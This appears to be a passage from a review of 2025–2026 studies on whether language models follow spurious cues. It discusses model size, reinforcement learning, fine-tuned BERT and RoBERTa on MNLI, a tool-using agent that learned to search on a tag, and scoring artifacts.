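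For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the loss fell from 39% to about 17% after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's size did not change, so training must explain the improvement. In another comparison, two copies of an untuned 3-billion-weight model learned from the same data, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The copy trained by imitation did better on the original problems but worse on the altered ones.

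The cues in Tang and colleagues' prompts point to a particular answer, but the extra numbers do not. The loss therefore measures how easily irrelevant information disrupts a model, which is a broader problem than relying on a learned link between cue and label.

#### Can larger models notice a cue without following it?

Two other studies from 2025 help distinguish whether a model notices a cue, follows it, or can solve the task without it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how models compare two entities by a numerical property. It checks each comparison against the numbers the model gives for the two entities, to see whether the model had the knowledge to answer without a surface cue. Models tended to rely on their own numbers when these were far apart and on surface cues when they were close. This pattern was strongest in the largest models, so they seem to choose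 more sensibly between their own numbers and surface cues.

*CUB* (2025) tests whether models use information supplied in the prompt. On two sets of realistic questions and claims, larger models generally used it better. On a third set, which includes statements that contradict well-known facts, larger models generally did worse. The paper suggests that they rely more on what they learned in training. A change to the prompt brought models close to a perfect score on the contradictory statements, so the lower scores show that larger models followed the text less, not that they were unable to use it.

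Larger models can also be better at picking up patterns from examples. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that large models can adopt labels that contradict what they learned in training, while smaller ones cannot. This helps when a user deliberately redefines the labels, but it could also make a model more sensitive to accidental cues.

#### Does the 7.7% result concern cues?

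In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems and found that small models were more accurate than large ones on 115 of them (7.7%). Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 points, and Hakim attributes their errors to overlong answers. The study did not add or remove cues, so it does not test whether larger models follow misleading cues more.

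The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, since Hakim selected the 115 problems because small models outperformed large ones on them. Some large models probably did badly on these problems by chance, so the gap would likely shrink in another test even if brevity had no effect.

### What about cues learned in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a particular task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether fine-tuned models use the cues in their training data. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue fell. This directly tests whether the classifier follows the cue, although the rewriting may change other features too.

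Of ten cues examined in MNLI's sentence pairs, such as shared words and negation, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither model relied on the cue that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it was strongly correlated with contradiction.

Both models were base versions, so the comparison mainly concerns pretraining. RoBERTa's advantage also depended on the task. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 74.5% on HANS, where the shared-words shortcut often fails, compared with about 52% for BERT. But on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT (55.7% versus 59.0%).

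Language models that use tools can also learn misleading cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a model, trained by reinforcement learning, that can decide to search the web or run code. When a tag resembling a web index number appeared in its factual training questions, the model learned to search whenever it saw the tag. On maths problems, where searching was unnecessary, the tag raised the paper's measure of search calls by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another.

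Code-related tags in the maths training problems had almost no such effect on most tests, although they were just as unevenly distributed. During training, the agent's accuracy improved steadily on factual questions but stayed fairly flat on maths, so it may have learned a cue only for the task it was improving at. The experiment shows that the agent followed a cue, but it does not compare model sizes.

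*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that consistency training made Gemma and Llama models less likely to follow cues but did not teach them to distinguish between cues.

In the same paper, models given several solved examples and a new question often answered every example again before reaching the question, so a program that read only the first line scored the wrong answer. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average score from 0.596 to 0.546. One trained Llama model scored almost the same as the original, and which of the two scored higher depended on how the researchers handled these lists of answers. If small and large models format their answers differently, scoring only the first line could create an apparent size effect or hide a real one.
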